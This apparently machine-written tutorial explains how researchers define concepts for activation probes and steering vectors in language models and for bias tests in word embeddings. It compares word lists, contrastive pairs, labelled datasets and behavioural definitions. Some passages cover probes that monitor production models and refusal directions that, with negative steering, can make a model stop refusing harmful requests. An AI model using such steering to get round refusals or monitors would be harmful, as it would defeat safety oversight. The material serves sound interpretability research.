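# Defining concepts for probes: word lists, contrasting examples, labelled data and model behaviour

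## Four ways to define a concept and how each becomes a direction

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes many numbers between receiving its input and producing its output, and since about 2016 researchers have trained small classifiers, usually called probes, on those numbers to learn what information they carry. Some probes serve research, e.g. on whether a model represents a sentence as true or false. Others monitor models in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs in public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed, so it takes far less compute than having a second language model read every conversation.

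Anyone who builds a probe must first decide which texts count as instances of the concept. This is difficult even for cyberattacks because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, a harmful prompt can closely resemble an ordinary request from someone defending a network. Researchers have defined concepts such as "deception" and "refusal" using word lists, contrasting prompts, labelled texts and records of what the model did. Each choice yields a probe, and probes with the same name often disagree. The disagreement may reflect something about the model, the fact that the concept has several parts, or the researcher's choice of examples.

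### Activations, layers and directions

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation at that layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list has 2,304 entries. The list is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

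The researcher therefore has to pick a layer and a token position before measuring anything. Many researchers read the last token, while others average over all tokens of the passage. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared nineteen rules for choosing or combining tokens, on seventeen concepts in three models. The last token and the average performed almost equally, while the first token did no better than guessing because it only marks the start of the text.

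A list of 2,304 numbers can represent an arrow in a space with 2,304 axes. A concept direction is an arrow in the same space that is meant to represent a concept. To score a text, the researcher projects its activation onto the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score counts as evidence that the concept is present.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that it can be tested only after someone has fixed the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the set of texts. They cite a study in which researchers trained linear probes on a model that had learned from records of Othello games. The probes were 62–75% accurate when stones were labelled black or white, and 99%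 accurate when they were labelled "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move.

### "Unsafe request", defined four ways

A concept's operationalization is the concrete rule for deciding which examples count as instances of it. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for "unsafe request".

The shortest way to define a concept is a **seed set**, which is a list of words. The list might contain "bomb", "poison", "hack" and "stab", with "cake", "soap", "paint" and "walk" as the opposing words. The researcher can feed the words to the model and compare their activations. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses only one word per concept. It starts from the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracts the average activation over a list of baseline words.

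Another method needs no input text. A model's last step holds one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and an activation that points along a token's vector makes that token more likely to come next. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, built a direction for cautious openings this way, from the vectors of "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" minus those of "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". With either method, the researcher has to choose the words, and the opposing list matters as much as the list itself. A seed set also has no context, so "kill" counts the same whether the object is a neighbour or a frozen computer program.

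**Contrastive pairs.** The researcher writes two inputs that should differ only in the concept, such as "How do I build a pipe bomb?" and "How do I build a pipe rack?" The method doesn't need many pairs. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences for each concept. The researcher still has to choose the wording, and can put the contrast in the text itself or in an instruction before it.

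In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of framing pairs of one correct and one faulty program. One prompt showed only the task and the program, another told the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code, and a third told it to write a correct or an incorrect solution. The best framing differed between the two benchmarks. The programs in a pair also differed in variable names and style, so the team made new pairs that isolated the fault. On one benchmark, a direction from the new pairs separated such pairs very well but failed to rank the benchmark's own candidate programs, so a direction learned from tightly controlled pairs may apply only narrowly.

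In a **labelled dataset**, people, rules or another model sort texts by whether the concept is present. This leaves open who or what does the labelling, and by what standard. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) counts a reply as harmful if following it could plausibly injure a person. For the test texts, two model judges had to agree with the label each text had by construction, and people checked 30–40% of them.

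Sometimes a text's label is just the collection it comes from. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts 450 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection with 450 harmless ones from the Alpaca collection. The contrast then also includes any other regular difference between the two collections, such as topic or phrasing. An attribute that is distinct from the concept but correlated with it in the examples is called a nuisance. Checkervarty's test sets mostly guard against one nuisance, topic, by giving the same prompt both a harmful and a harmless reply.

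*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* calls its direction a "refusal direction", but its labels describe the requests, not whether the model refused them.

**A behavioural definition.** This definition sorts requests by what the model did. The researcher sends many requests, collects the replies, and compares the requests that the model refused with those that it answered, if possible among requests of equal harmfulness. The researcher also has to decide which replies count as refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a reply as a refusal if it redirects the user to lawful alternatives, but as compliance if it voices concern and then supplies the content, or gives partial help that includes harmful details. A stricter or looser judge would label some replies differently.

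The same approach works for beliefs. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts arguments into valid and invalid by the model's own verdicts, including its mistaken ones, because it studies what the model takes to be valid. But a behavioural rule can pick out something other than what its name suggests. Sadeghi and Becker wanted a direction for "unknown". They let each model answer a factual question six times and counted the question as unknown if none of the six answers was correct. The models often declined to answer, so abstentions made up 68–92% of the "unknown" class. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the resulting direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

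On-policy text is generated by the model under study, while off-policy text comes from elsewhere. A behavioural definition needs on-policy text because it sorts the model's own replies, whereas the other definitions usually rely on off-policy text. Mixing the two is risky because the resulting direction may partly separate two writing styles rather than the concept. In *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, for example, the model under study wrote the negative examples for each concept, but a different model wrote the positive ones.

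### From examples to a vector

A definition only yields two heaps of activations, positive and negative. An estimator turns them into a vector. The most common estimator is the difference in means:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^{+} \; - \; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} a_j^{-}$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the activations of the $i$-th positive and $j$-th negative examples, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The formula works equally well whether or not the examples are paired. It captures every property that differs on average between the two sets, including unintended ones.

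Logistic regression finds a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $w \cdot a + b$, mapped to a value between 0 and 1, best predicts the label. It fits all the individual activations, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, whereas the difference in means depends only on the two averages.

The first principal component of pair differences is the axis along which the differences between the two members of each pair vary most. It represents whatever dominates that variation, which could be harmfulness or text length. Its sign is arbitrary, so the researcher needs some labelled examples to determine which end means "unsafe". *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of the differences at random, so that a difference common to all pairs shows up as variation. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*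 (2024) describes a version that draws the pairs at random, so this step needs no labels.

Two directions for the same concept can therefore differ because the examples differ or because the estimators do. Separating these effects requires changing one while holding the other fixed. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) compares five estimators on the same set of short film reviews. Comparing a word list with a difference in means to a labelled dataset with logistic regression changes both the examples and the estimator, so it can't show which change caused a difference between the directions.

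### Cosine similarity, AUROC and steering

Cosine similarity compares the directions themselves, without any test texts:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine of two directions is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of axes, almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular. Their cosine typically has a size of about one divided by the square root of the number of axes, which is about 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B. A cosine of 0.3 would therefore be well above chance but still far from 1.

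Two directions that both work may have little in common. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and about invented ones such as "Norlandia". The difference in means between the two groups of questions separated them almost perfectly, and so did the word-list direction for cautious openings, but the cosine between the two directions was 0.11.

The same team built a refusal direction from "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Its cosine with the cautious-opening direction was 0.12, and in four models the figure stayed between 0.12 and 0.20, which the team treats as a signature that holds across models. Some of this similarity probably comes from the researchers' choice of words, because "I" is promoted in both contrasts and "The" is subtracted in both, while "It" changes sides. If the vectors of different tokens were all perpendicular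 and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11, though real token vectors don't meet those conditions exactly.

A high cosine similarity can also mislead. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Proxy Presumption* that a large shared nuisance, such as a common topic, can dominate the similarity between whole-document vectors and hide a difference in the concept of interest. The same algebra applies to concept directions, so two contrasts with the same flaw will produce similar directions. Similarity is therefore only part of the evidence that a measurement tracks the concept it is named after (construct validity).

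The usual measure of detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. AUROC needs no threshold, but it does need labelled test texts, and those labels again depend on how the concept is operationalized. It can also be high simply because positive and negative texts use different words. For the concepts in *AxBench*, a difference in means reached an average AUROC of 0.942 and a logistic probe trained on the same data reached 0.940, while a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914.

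To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, $a' = a + \alpha v$, and observes whether the output changes. For "unsafe request", the researcher would check whether the model starts to refuse harmless questions or, with a negative $\alpha$, stops refusing harmful ones. Researchers must choose the strength $\alpha$ carefully, because adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction disturbs the text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

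Testing whether a direction detects a concept is different from testing whether it causes a behaviour, because a direction can score well by picking up anything that correlates with the concept, whether or not the model uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between showing that a linear readout can recover information from an activation and showing that the model's later computation depends on that information. A probe shows only that the information can be recovered. In the Norlandia experiment by Galeone and colleagues, the difference in means detected invented places almost perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

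The estimator alone can open such a gap. Sadeghi and Becker computed a whole family of directions from the same examples. At one end is the plain difference in means. Toward the other end the formula increasingly discounts axes along which texts of the same class scatter widely:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

In this expression, $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ measures the scatter within the classes, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger correction. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best detectors in the family reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference in means. But when they steered for truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. The correction tilts the direction away from the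 line joining the two class means, which helps to classify texts but does little to move an activation from one class to the other. For sentiment, the two directions steered almost equally well.

*AxBench* fits this pattern. The difference in means and the logistic probe detected concepts about equally well, but their steering scores were 0.239 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), on conflicting instructions, reports the opposite order. The difference in means separated the classes best but had a steering score of only 0.156, while an average of several logistic-regression directions had the highest steering score, 0.530. No estimator is a safe choice for every purpose, so a detection score cannot replace a steering experiment. Different directions may also steer similarly, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds for several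 kinds of refusal.

### An invented example with three axes

This example uses invented numbers and an imaginary model whose activations have only three axes: harmful content, readiness to refuse, and threatening vocabulary. A researcher defines "unsafe request" in each of the four ways and takes a difference in means every time, so that only the definition varies.

The direction from the word list captures little besides vocabulary. The paired prompts, one about a bomb and the other about a rack, differ in harm, but the bomb prompt also uses more threatening words and the model is more likely to refuse it. The labelled texts include politely phrased harmful requests and harmless ones full of violent words, so differences in vocabulary nearly cancel out. For the behavioural definition, the researcher subtracts activations for answered requests from those for equally harmful refused ones,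 which leaves only the model's readiness to refuse.

| Definition | Direction (harm, refusal, vocabulary) | Cosine with word list | Cosine with pairs | Cosine with labels | Cosine with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | (0.2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Paired prompts | (1, 0.9, 0.6) | 0.53 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Labelled texts | (1, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Refused minus answered | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 1 |

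For example, the dot product of the pairs and labels directions is 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.33. Their lengths are about 1.47 and 1.05, so the entry is 1.33 / (1.47 × 1.05) ≈ 0.86.

The labelled-text and paired-prompt directions have a cosine of 0.86, but they can still rank two requests in opposite orders. In the first request, a user politely asks for help getting into a neighbour's bank account, and the model detects no reason to refuse, which gives the coordinates (1, 0, 0). In the second, a user asks how to kill a frozen program, and the model leans towards refusing because of the word "kill", which gives (0, 1, 1). With all directions scaled to length one, the labelled-text direction gives the bank request 0.95 and the frozen program 0.38, which is the right order. The paired-prompt direction gives them 0.68 and 1.02, so it ranks the harmless request as more unsafe. The word-list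 and behavioural directions make the same mistake.

The four directions also differ in how strongly they steer the model. Suppose that refusals depend only on the refusal axis. A push of length one along the behavioural direction then moves the activation by 1 on that axis, compared with 0.61 for the paired-prompt direction, 0.29 for the labelled-text direction and 0 for the word-list direction. A researcher can make up for the weaker effect of the labelled-text direction by pushing three and a half times as hard. Refusals then change as much as with the behavioural direction, but the activation also moves by 3.3 on the harm axis, which a count of refusals would not detect.

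A real model has no such named axes, so researchers have to infer the composition of a direction from what it does. When they have defined one concept in several ways, they can check whether the resulting directions have high cosine similarity, detect the same examples, and have the same effect when added to the model's activations.

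## Gender and social groups: word lists in word embeddings

Word lists became a standard way to define concepts in research on static word embeddings. A static embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, often of 100 to 300 numbers. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute the table from a large body of text, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. A word's vector is the same in every context, so "man" has the same vector in "a tall man" and "man the station". The table contains no sentences to label and no behaviour to record, so researchers have to define a concept such as "female" or "unpleasant" with a list of words. Researchers also build vectors from words in current language models, but with a static embedding they can easily change the list and keep everything else fixed.

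### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a word2vec embedding of Google News articles. They began with a single word pair, subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projecting the vectors for occupations onto the difference. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were the most female by this measure, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were the most male. The projections correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was.

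If gender were a single fixed offset, every pair would give the same difference vector. The team found that they don't. Each pair carries associations of its own, and some words have other meanings, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Word counts in any finite text are also noisy. The team therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, Mary–John, mother–father and female–male:

1. For each pair, average the two vectors and subtract that average from both. What "mother" and "father" share, such as being parents, drops out, leaving two half-differences that point in opposite directions.
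2. Pool the twenty half-differences.
3. Take their first principal component.

One axis, called the gender direction, accounted for most of the variation. The cosine between a word's vector and this direction measures how gendered the word is.

However, the ten pairs differed in how accurately they classified words by gender. Crowd workers had supplied words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". For each pair, the team measured how often these words lay closer to the member of the matching gender. She–he was right for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Mary–John did better on stereotyped words (87%) than on definitional ones (75%), while female–male did better on definitional words (84%) than on stereotyped ones (75%). The word "male" fell on the female side of the combined direction, which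 the team speculates is due to phrases like "male nurse".

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, took their lists from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can, and they are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words than when insects do. The Word Embedding Association Test, usually shortened to WEAT, replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, flowers and insects), and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word $w$ gets a score:

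$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Suppose attribute lists A and B have two words each. A target word has cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 with the words in list A, and 0.1 and 0.3 with those in list B. The averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so the word scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score means the word is closer, on average, to list A.

The effect size is the difference between the average scores of the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words. It can't exceed 2. To test significance, the researcher pools the target words, splits them into halves in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the original lists.

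The team found that flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Male names were more associated with career and female names with family (1.81), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). For the names from a well-known experiment with job applications, the team used two versions of the pleasant and unpleasant word lists. The effect size was 1.50 with the longer lists, from 1998, and 1.28 with lists of eight words each, from 2002. Changing only these words changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

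The journal version, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), made the test a standard tool. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word embeddings. The benchmark's significance test covers only the words on the lists, so even a tiny p-value doesn't show that another researcher's words for the same concept would produce the same result.

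### One embedding, different words

With one target word on each side, the effect size doesn't show how far apart the two words' scores are, because any difference gives the maximum of 2. If one word scores 0.3 and the other 0.1, the difference is 0.2, the standard deviation of the two scores is 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives 2. Scores of 0.300 and 0.299 would also give 2. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved this and used it to show how much the attribute words matter. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman", and both results counted as highly significant.

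Those examples are contrived, since real tests use longer lists. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) ran a fairer comparison in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. They kept the Google News embedding and a list of 320 professions, and scored every profession with each of Bolukbasi's ten pairs separately. All ten pairs gave the same gender for only about a quarter of the professions. Agreement between the pairs was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By one scoring rule, "surgeon" was male with she–he but female with woman–man. Agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy, which differ only in capitalization, was only 0.03.

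Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed a replacement score, relational inner product association, which projects the word onto the difference between the two words of a pair. They argued that the choice of pair would barely affect the score if all pairs had roughly the same difference vector. Bolukbasi's team had already found that gender pairs don't meet this condition, and in Zhang's comparison the replacement was about as unstable as the original (0.42).

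In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested whether gender scores depend on the random numbers from which an embedding's training starts. They trained 32 embeddings for each combination of corpus and algorithm, changing only those numbers. Most gender scores were consistent across embeddings, although rare words did worse. Scores were also mostly consistent among the words within a list, such as eight words for "math". Agreement between scoring rules was low for most words, even though the scores from any two rules had an overall correlation of 0.84 to 0.92. Chance in training therefore explains little of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found, all of which arose within one finished embedding.

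### "Bad Seeds": 178 published lists

Single pairs are an easy target, because one odd word can dominate them. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, examined whole lists instead. They gathered 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where the words had come from. Many papers used more than one source:

| Source of the words | Papers (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the texts under study | 7 |
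| Re-used from earlier research on bias | 7 |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Picked by hand | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and sentiment lexicons | 3 |
| Supplied or checked by crowd workers | 2 |
| Taken from population data, such as a census | 2 |

The papers didn't always explain why their authors chose these words. In one case, Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list.

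They then tested the lists on small collections of the kind a social scientist might study: 8,888 New York Times articles, about 28,000 Wikipedia articles (the WikiText collection), and two sets of Goodreads book reviews, one for romance and one for history and biography. A few documents can shift a word's vector in a small collection, so the researchers drew 20 bootstrapped samples of each collection (picking documents at random with replacement) and trained a separate embedding on each. Averaging over the 20 embeddings reduces the influence of single documents.

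Antoniak and Mimno imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They measured how close each of six published "female" word lists was to the average vector of Caliskan's unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance reviews but widely different results for history and biography reviews, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they used. Results also varied in a pretrained Google News embedding to a similar degree, so small collections are not the only cause.

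The six lists labelled "female" variously cover women, female titles and roles, and jobs that people associate with women. Three consist mostly of everyday words such as "woman", "girl" and "she". A fourth adds "empress", "duchess" and "witch", and a fifth has "nun", "coquette" and "heroine". The sixth contains only stereotyped occupations such as "nanny", "stylist" and "librarians", and no words that are female by definition. These choices can affect the results. In a history review, for example, "empress" probably refers to a particular ruler, and her reputation then affects the score for women in general.

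**Coherence.** Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well two opposing lists separate. They took the difference in means between the lists as a direction and ranked every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with it. Coherence is the gap between the average ranks of the two lists, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for WikiText:

| Pair of lists | Examples | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
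| Career and family | executive, salary / home, parents | 0.933 |
| Female and male, eight words each | sister, she / brother, he | 0.909 |
| Female and male, long lists | countrywoman, sororal / countryman, fraternal | 0.375 |
| Asian and Chinese surnames | cho, wong / chung, liu | 0.110 |
| Black and white surnames | harris, howard / harris, nelson | 0.050 |

The last pair fails for a simple reason. Each list has twenty surnames, and nineteen of them, including Harris, Robinson, Jackson and Williams, are on both. The only difference is that the "black" list has Howard where the "white" list has Nelson. Subtracting one average from the other cancels everything else:

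$$\bar{x}_{\text{black}} - \bar{x}_{\text{white}} = \frac{x_{\text{howard}} - x_{\text{nelson}}}{20}$$

The supposed direction for race therefore runs from Nelson to Howard. The shared names have the same ranks in both lists, so the average ranks can differ by only a twentieth of the difference between these two names' ranks. If the ranks are scaled by the size of the vocabulary, coherence cannot exceed 0.05, which is the value in the table. The surnames came from an earlier study, and Antoniak and Mimno note that census data on surnames cannot separate some American racial categories. A better embedding would not help, because the problem is entirely in the definition.

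A high coherence score shows that two word lists differ, but not that either represents the concept in its label. For example, the researchers generated lists at random from neighbouring words, and one pair, "murder, rape, manslaughter" and "distinctions, similarities, friction", scored 1.000 on the New York Times articles.

### Sources of the instability

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed why the association test depends on how common the attribute words are. In the embeddings they studied, the length of a word's vector depends on its frequency. A neutral target word can have the same dot product with two attribute words, but cosine similarity divides each product by the length of the attribute word's vector. If one attribute word is more common, the two cosines differ, and the neutral word looks biased. "Man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections, but pleasant and unpleasant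 words may not be.

The target word's frequency also affects its score. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) found that common words tended to score as male in both word2vec and GloVe. This persisted after they shuffled the words of the texts at random, which destroys any real association, so the effect comes from the metric. This is a particular problem for names, because minority names are often rarer. In *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), the negative associations of names predicted racial animus only through how often the names occurred.

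The direction found for a social group can depend on the part of speech of the listed words, such as whether they are names or pronouns. Antoniak and Mimno cite a study of contextual embeddings in which some of these directions represented age instead of gender.

Some published word lists contain stereotypes. One list for "domestic work" includes "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who uses it to test whether women are associated with housework has partly assumed the answer. A list for "ugliness" includes "fat" and "wrinkled". The most troubling example is a pair of lists for racial "roles", with "slave", "criminal" and "homeless" on the black side and "manager", "executive", "leader", "redneck" and "hillbilly" on the white side. Antoniak and Mimno found that these lists gave a cleaner direction than lists of black and white first names, so a researcher who judged lists only by how cleanly they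 separate would choose the stereotyped ones.

A word list that worked in one setting may not suit another collection of texts. Caliskan's team had to drop some of the African American names on the psychologists' list because they were too rare in the web text, and removed as many European American names to keep the lists equal. Words can also change meaning between collections. "Cancer" is on Caliskan's unpleasant list, but some texts may mention the disease more often in connection with one group.

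When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled Bolukbasi's pairs, so that "herself" was paired with "man", the single dominant component disappeared. The mismatched pairs probably differ in grammar and family role as well as gender. Shuffling had the opposite effect on words for rich and poor, producing a component that explained more variance than the one from the intended pairs. Taking the difference between the means of the two word lists avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the words are paired.

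van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work at the University of Amsterdam and had to write all the code themselves because the original was not public. They confirmed that published "female" lists differ widely in their closeness to unpleasantness, that shuffling the pairs can spoil a direction, and that overlapping lists separate poorly. The original study had also found that the more similar two generated lists were, the less variance their main component explained (a correlation of −0.67 on WikiText). The reproduction found the same trend on WikiText and the New York Times, but on the Goodreads reviews it was nearly absent or slightly reversed. Coherence, however, fell as similarity rose in all four collections.

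### Seventeen sentiment lexicons

*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2019) provides the best evidence that different word lists can give similar results. Rozado built axes for gender, ethnicity, age, wealth, religion, politics and other categories in seven pretrained embeddings, and projected positive and negative words onto them. If positive words tend to fall towards one end of an axis, the embedding associates the group at that end with positive sentiment. Rozado repeated this with 17 sentiment lexicons, from the 50 words of the association test to large collections such as the Harvard General Inquirer, with 3,623 words. The lexicons' results had an average correlation of 0.84 across the axes.

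The 50-word list was one of the lexicons that could mislead. On the male-female axis it showed no association with sentiment, while the other lexicons often placed positive words nearer the female end. On the religion axis it suggested a bias against faith, while most of the others showed a mild bias against lack of faith. A larger lexicon could also mislead. The one with 3,623 words showed no substantial bias against common nouns for African Americans, whereas many others showed a slight but consistent one.

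This is compatible with *Bad Seeds*. A correlation across many axes is due in large part to strong associations, such as those of wealth, youth and beauty with positive words, which appear with nearly any reasonable lexicon. The choice of words can change the result for weak associations, so a researcher interested in one particular group cannot rely on the average.

Rozado also deleted a random quarter, half or three quarters of the words that define the axes, repeating each test 500 times. Deleting a quarter made almost no difference. Larger cuts often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them. Zhang and colleagues found instability, perhaps because they compared single pairs, while Rozado averaged several words at each end of an axis.

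### When a longer list helps

A simplified model shows what averaging can and cannot do. Suppose the vector of each word on a list is the sum of the intended concept $c$, something else that all the words on the list share, $b$, and a peculiarity of its own, $e_i$. The average of $n$ words is then:

$$\bar{x} = c + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the peculiarities are unrelated, their average shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a list of 100 words has about a tenth of the noise of a single word. The shared component $b$ does not shrink. Deleting words at random, as Rozado did, tests only for the noise, because the remaining words still share $b$. To detect $b$, a researcher needs a list compiled on a different principle.

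In Rozado's results, most embeddings placed positive terms nearer the female end when gender was defined by words such as "woman" and "man". When it was defined by popular female and male first names, the association was close to neutral in five of the seven embeddings. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) likewise found no clear difference in sentiment between male and female names, using larger word lists than the original association test. The name lists are long and very stable when names are removed, so noise is an unlikely explanation. Names and common nouns define "gender" differently, and adding more names would not make the two results agree.

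Longer lists can even be worse if the added words are poorly chosen. In the coherence table, the long female and male lists, with more than fifty words each, scored only 0.375, while the lists of eight scored 0.909. Many of the added words are rare, such as "sororal", and some pairs differ in more than gender. A governess, for example, teaches children, while a governor runs a state.

Lexicons can also give matching results because they share a flaw. Rozado points out that sentiment lexicons often label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although the first describes a victim and the second a fault of character. An embedding that linked a group with suffering could score as negatively as one that linked it with cruelty, and seventeen lexicons that all labelled words this way would give the same result. For conservatives, Rozado checked this by comparing the political axis with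 thousands of pairs of opposites, and found that the negative words were mostly about character.

Word lists can miss biases that their compilers didn't consider. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an expert in the United States who doesn't think to test for caste and so overlooks a bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper proposes an algorithm that searches for biased groups of words automatically.

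Evidence from outside the embedding is a stronger check on a word list than another list is. Caliskan's team scored 50 occupations with eight female and eight male words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. This supports using the sixteen words to measure how occupations divide by gender, but not to measure whether a system treats women unfairly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that association scores in an embedding did not predict bias in the applications built on it.

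## Emotions and everyday words: single words, opposites and stories

A static embedding gives "bank" the same vector everywhere, but a language model's activation for the word differs after "river" and after "savings". To define a concept with a word, a researcher must therefore also choose a text to put the word in and something to subtract from its activation.

### One word in a prompt

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic gave the company's Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}", with a word such as "dust" or "poetry". The concept vector is the activation at the last token before the reply, minus the average activation at that position for other randomly chosen words. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share, such as the request for information. Because the model is about to start its answer at that token, the vector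 for "dust" may represent what the model would say about dust as much as the word itself.

To test the vectors, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added a vector, and asked whether it detected anything. At the best layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Stronger injections made it talk about the concept instead of answering, so the vectors carry some of the word's meaning. Lindsey warns that they may carry other meanings too.

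The recipe defines only one end of a direction, so the opposite of "dust minus the average word" doesn't represent any particular concept. When Lindsey injected reversed vectors, Opus 4.1 still reported injected thoughts, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tried the recipe on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They subtracted the average of 50 baseline words and averaged over all tokens of the prompt. For abstract concepts such as betrayal, they replaced the single word with 20 sentences that express the concept and 20 that express a contrasting one. Strong injections at the earliest layer made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it had detected a thought, but they raised "yes" answers by almost exactly the same amount for questions such as whether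 humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A vector named after a concept can therefore change answers in ways unrelated to that concept. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers in a similar check on Opus 4.1, so the effect may depend on the model or on details of the recipe.

### Four texts around the same word

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared four texts that a word can be placed in, and checked the resulting vectors against word associations in each model's own answers. The study used 5,000 common English nouns and eight open models.

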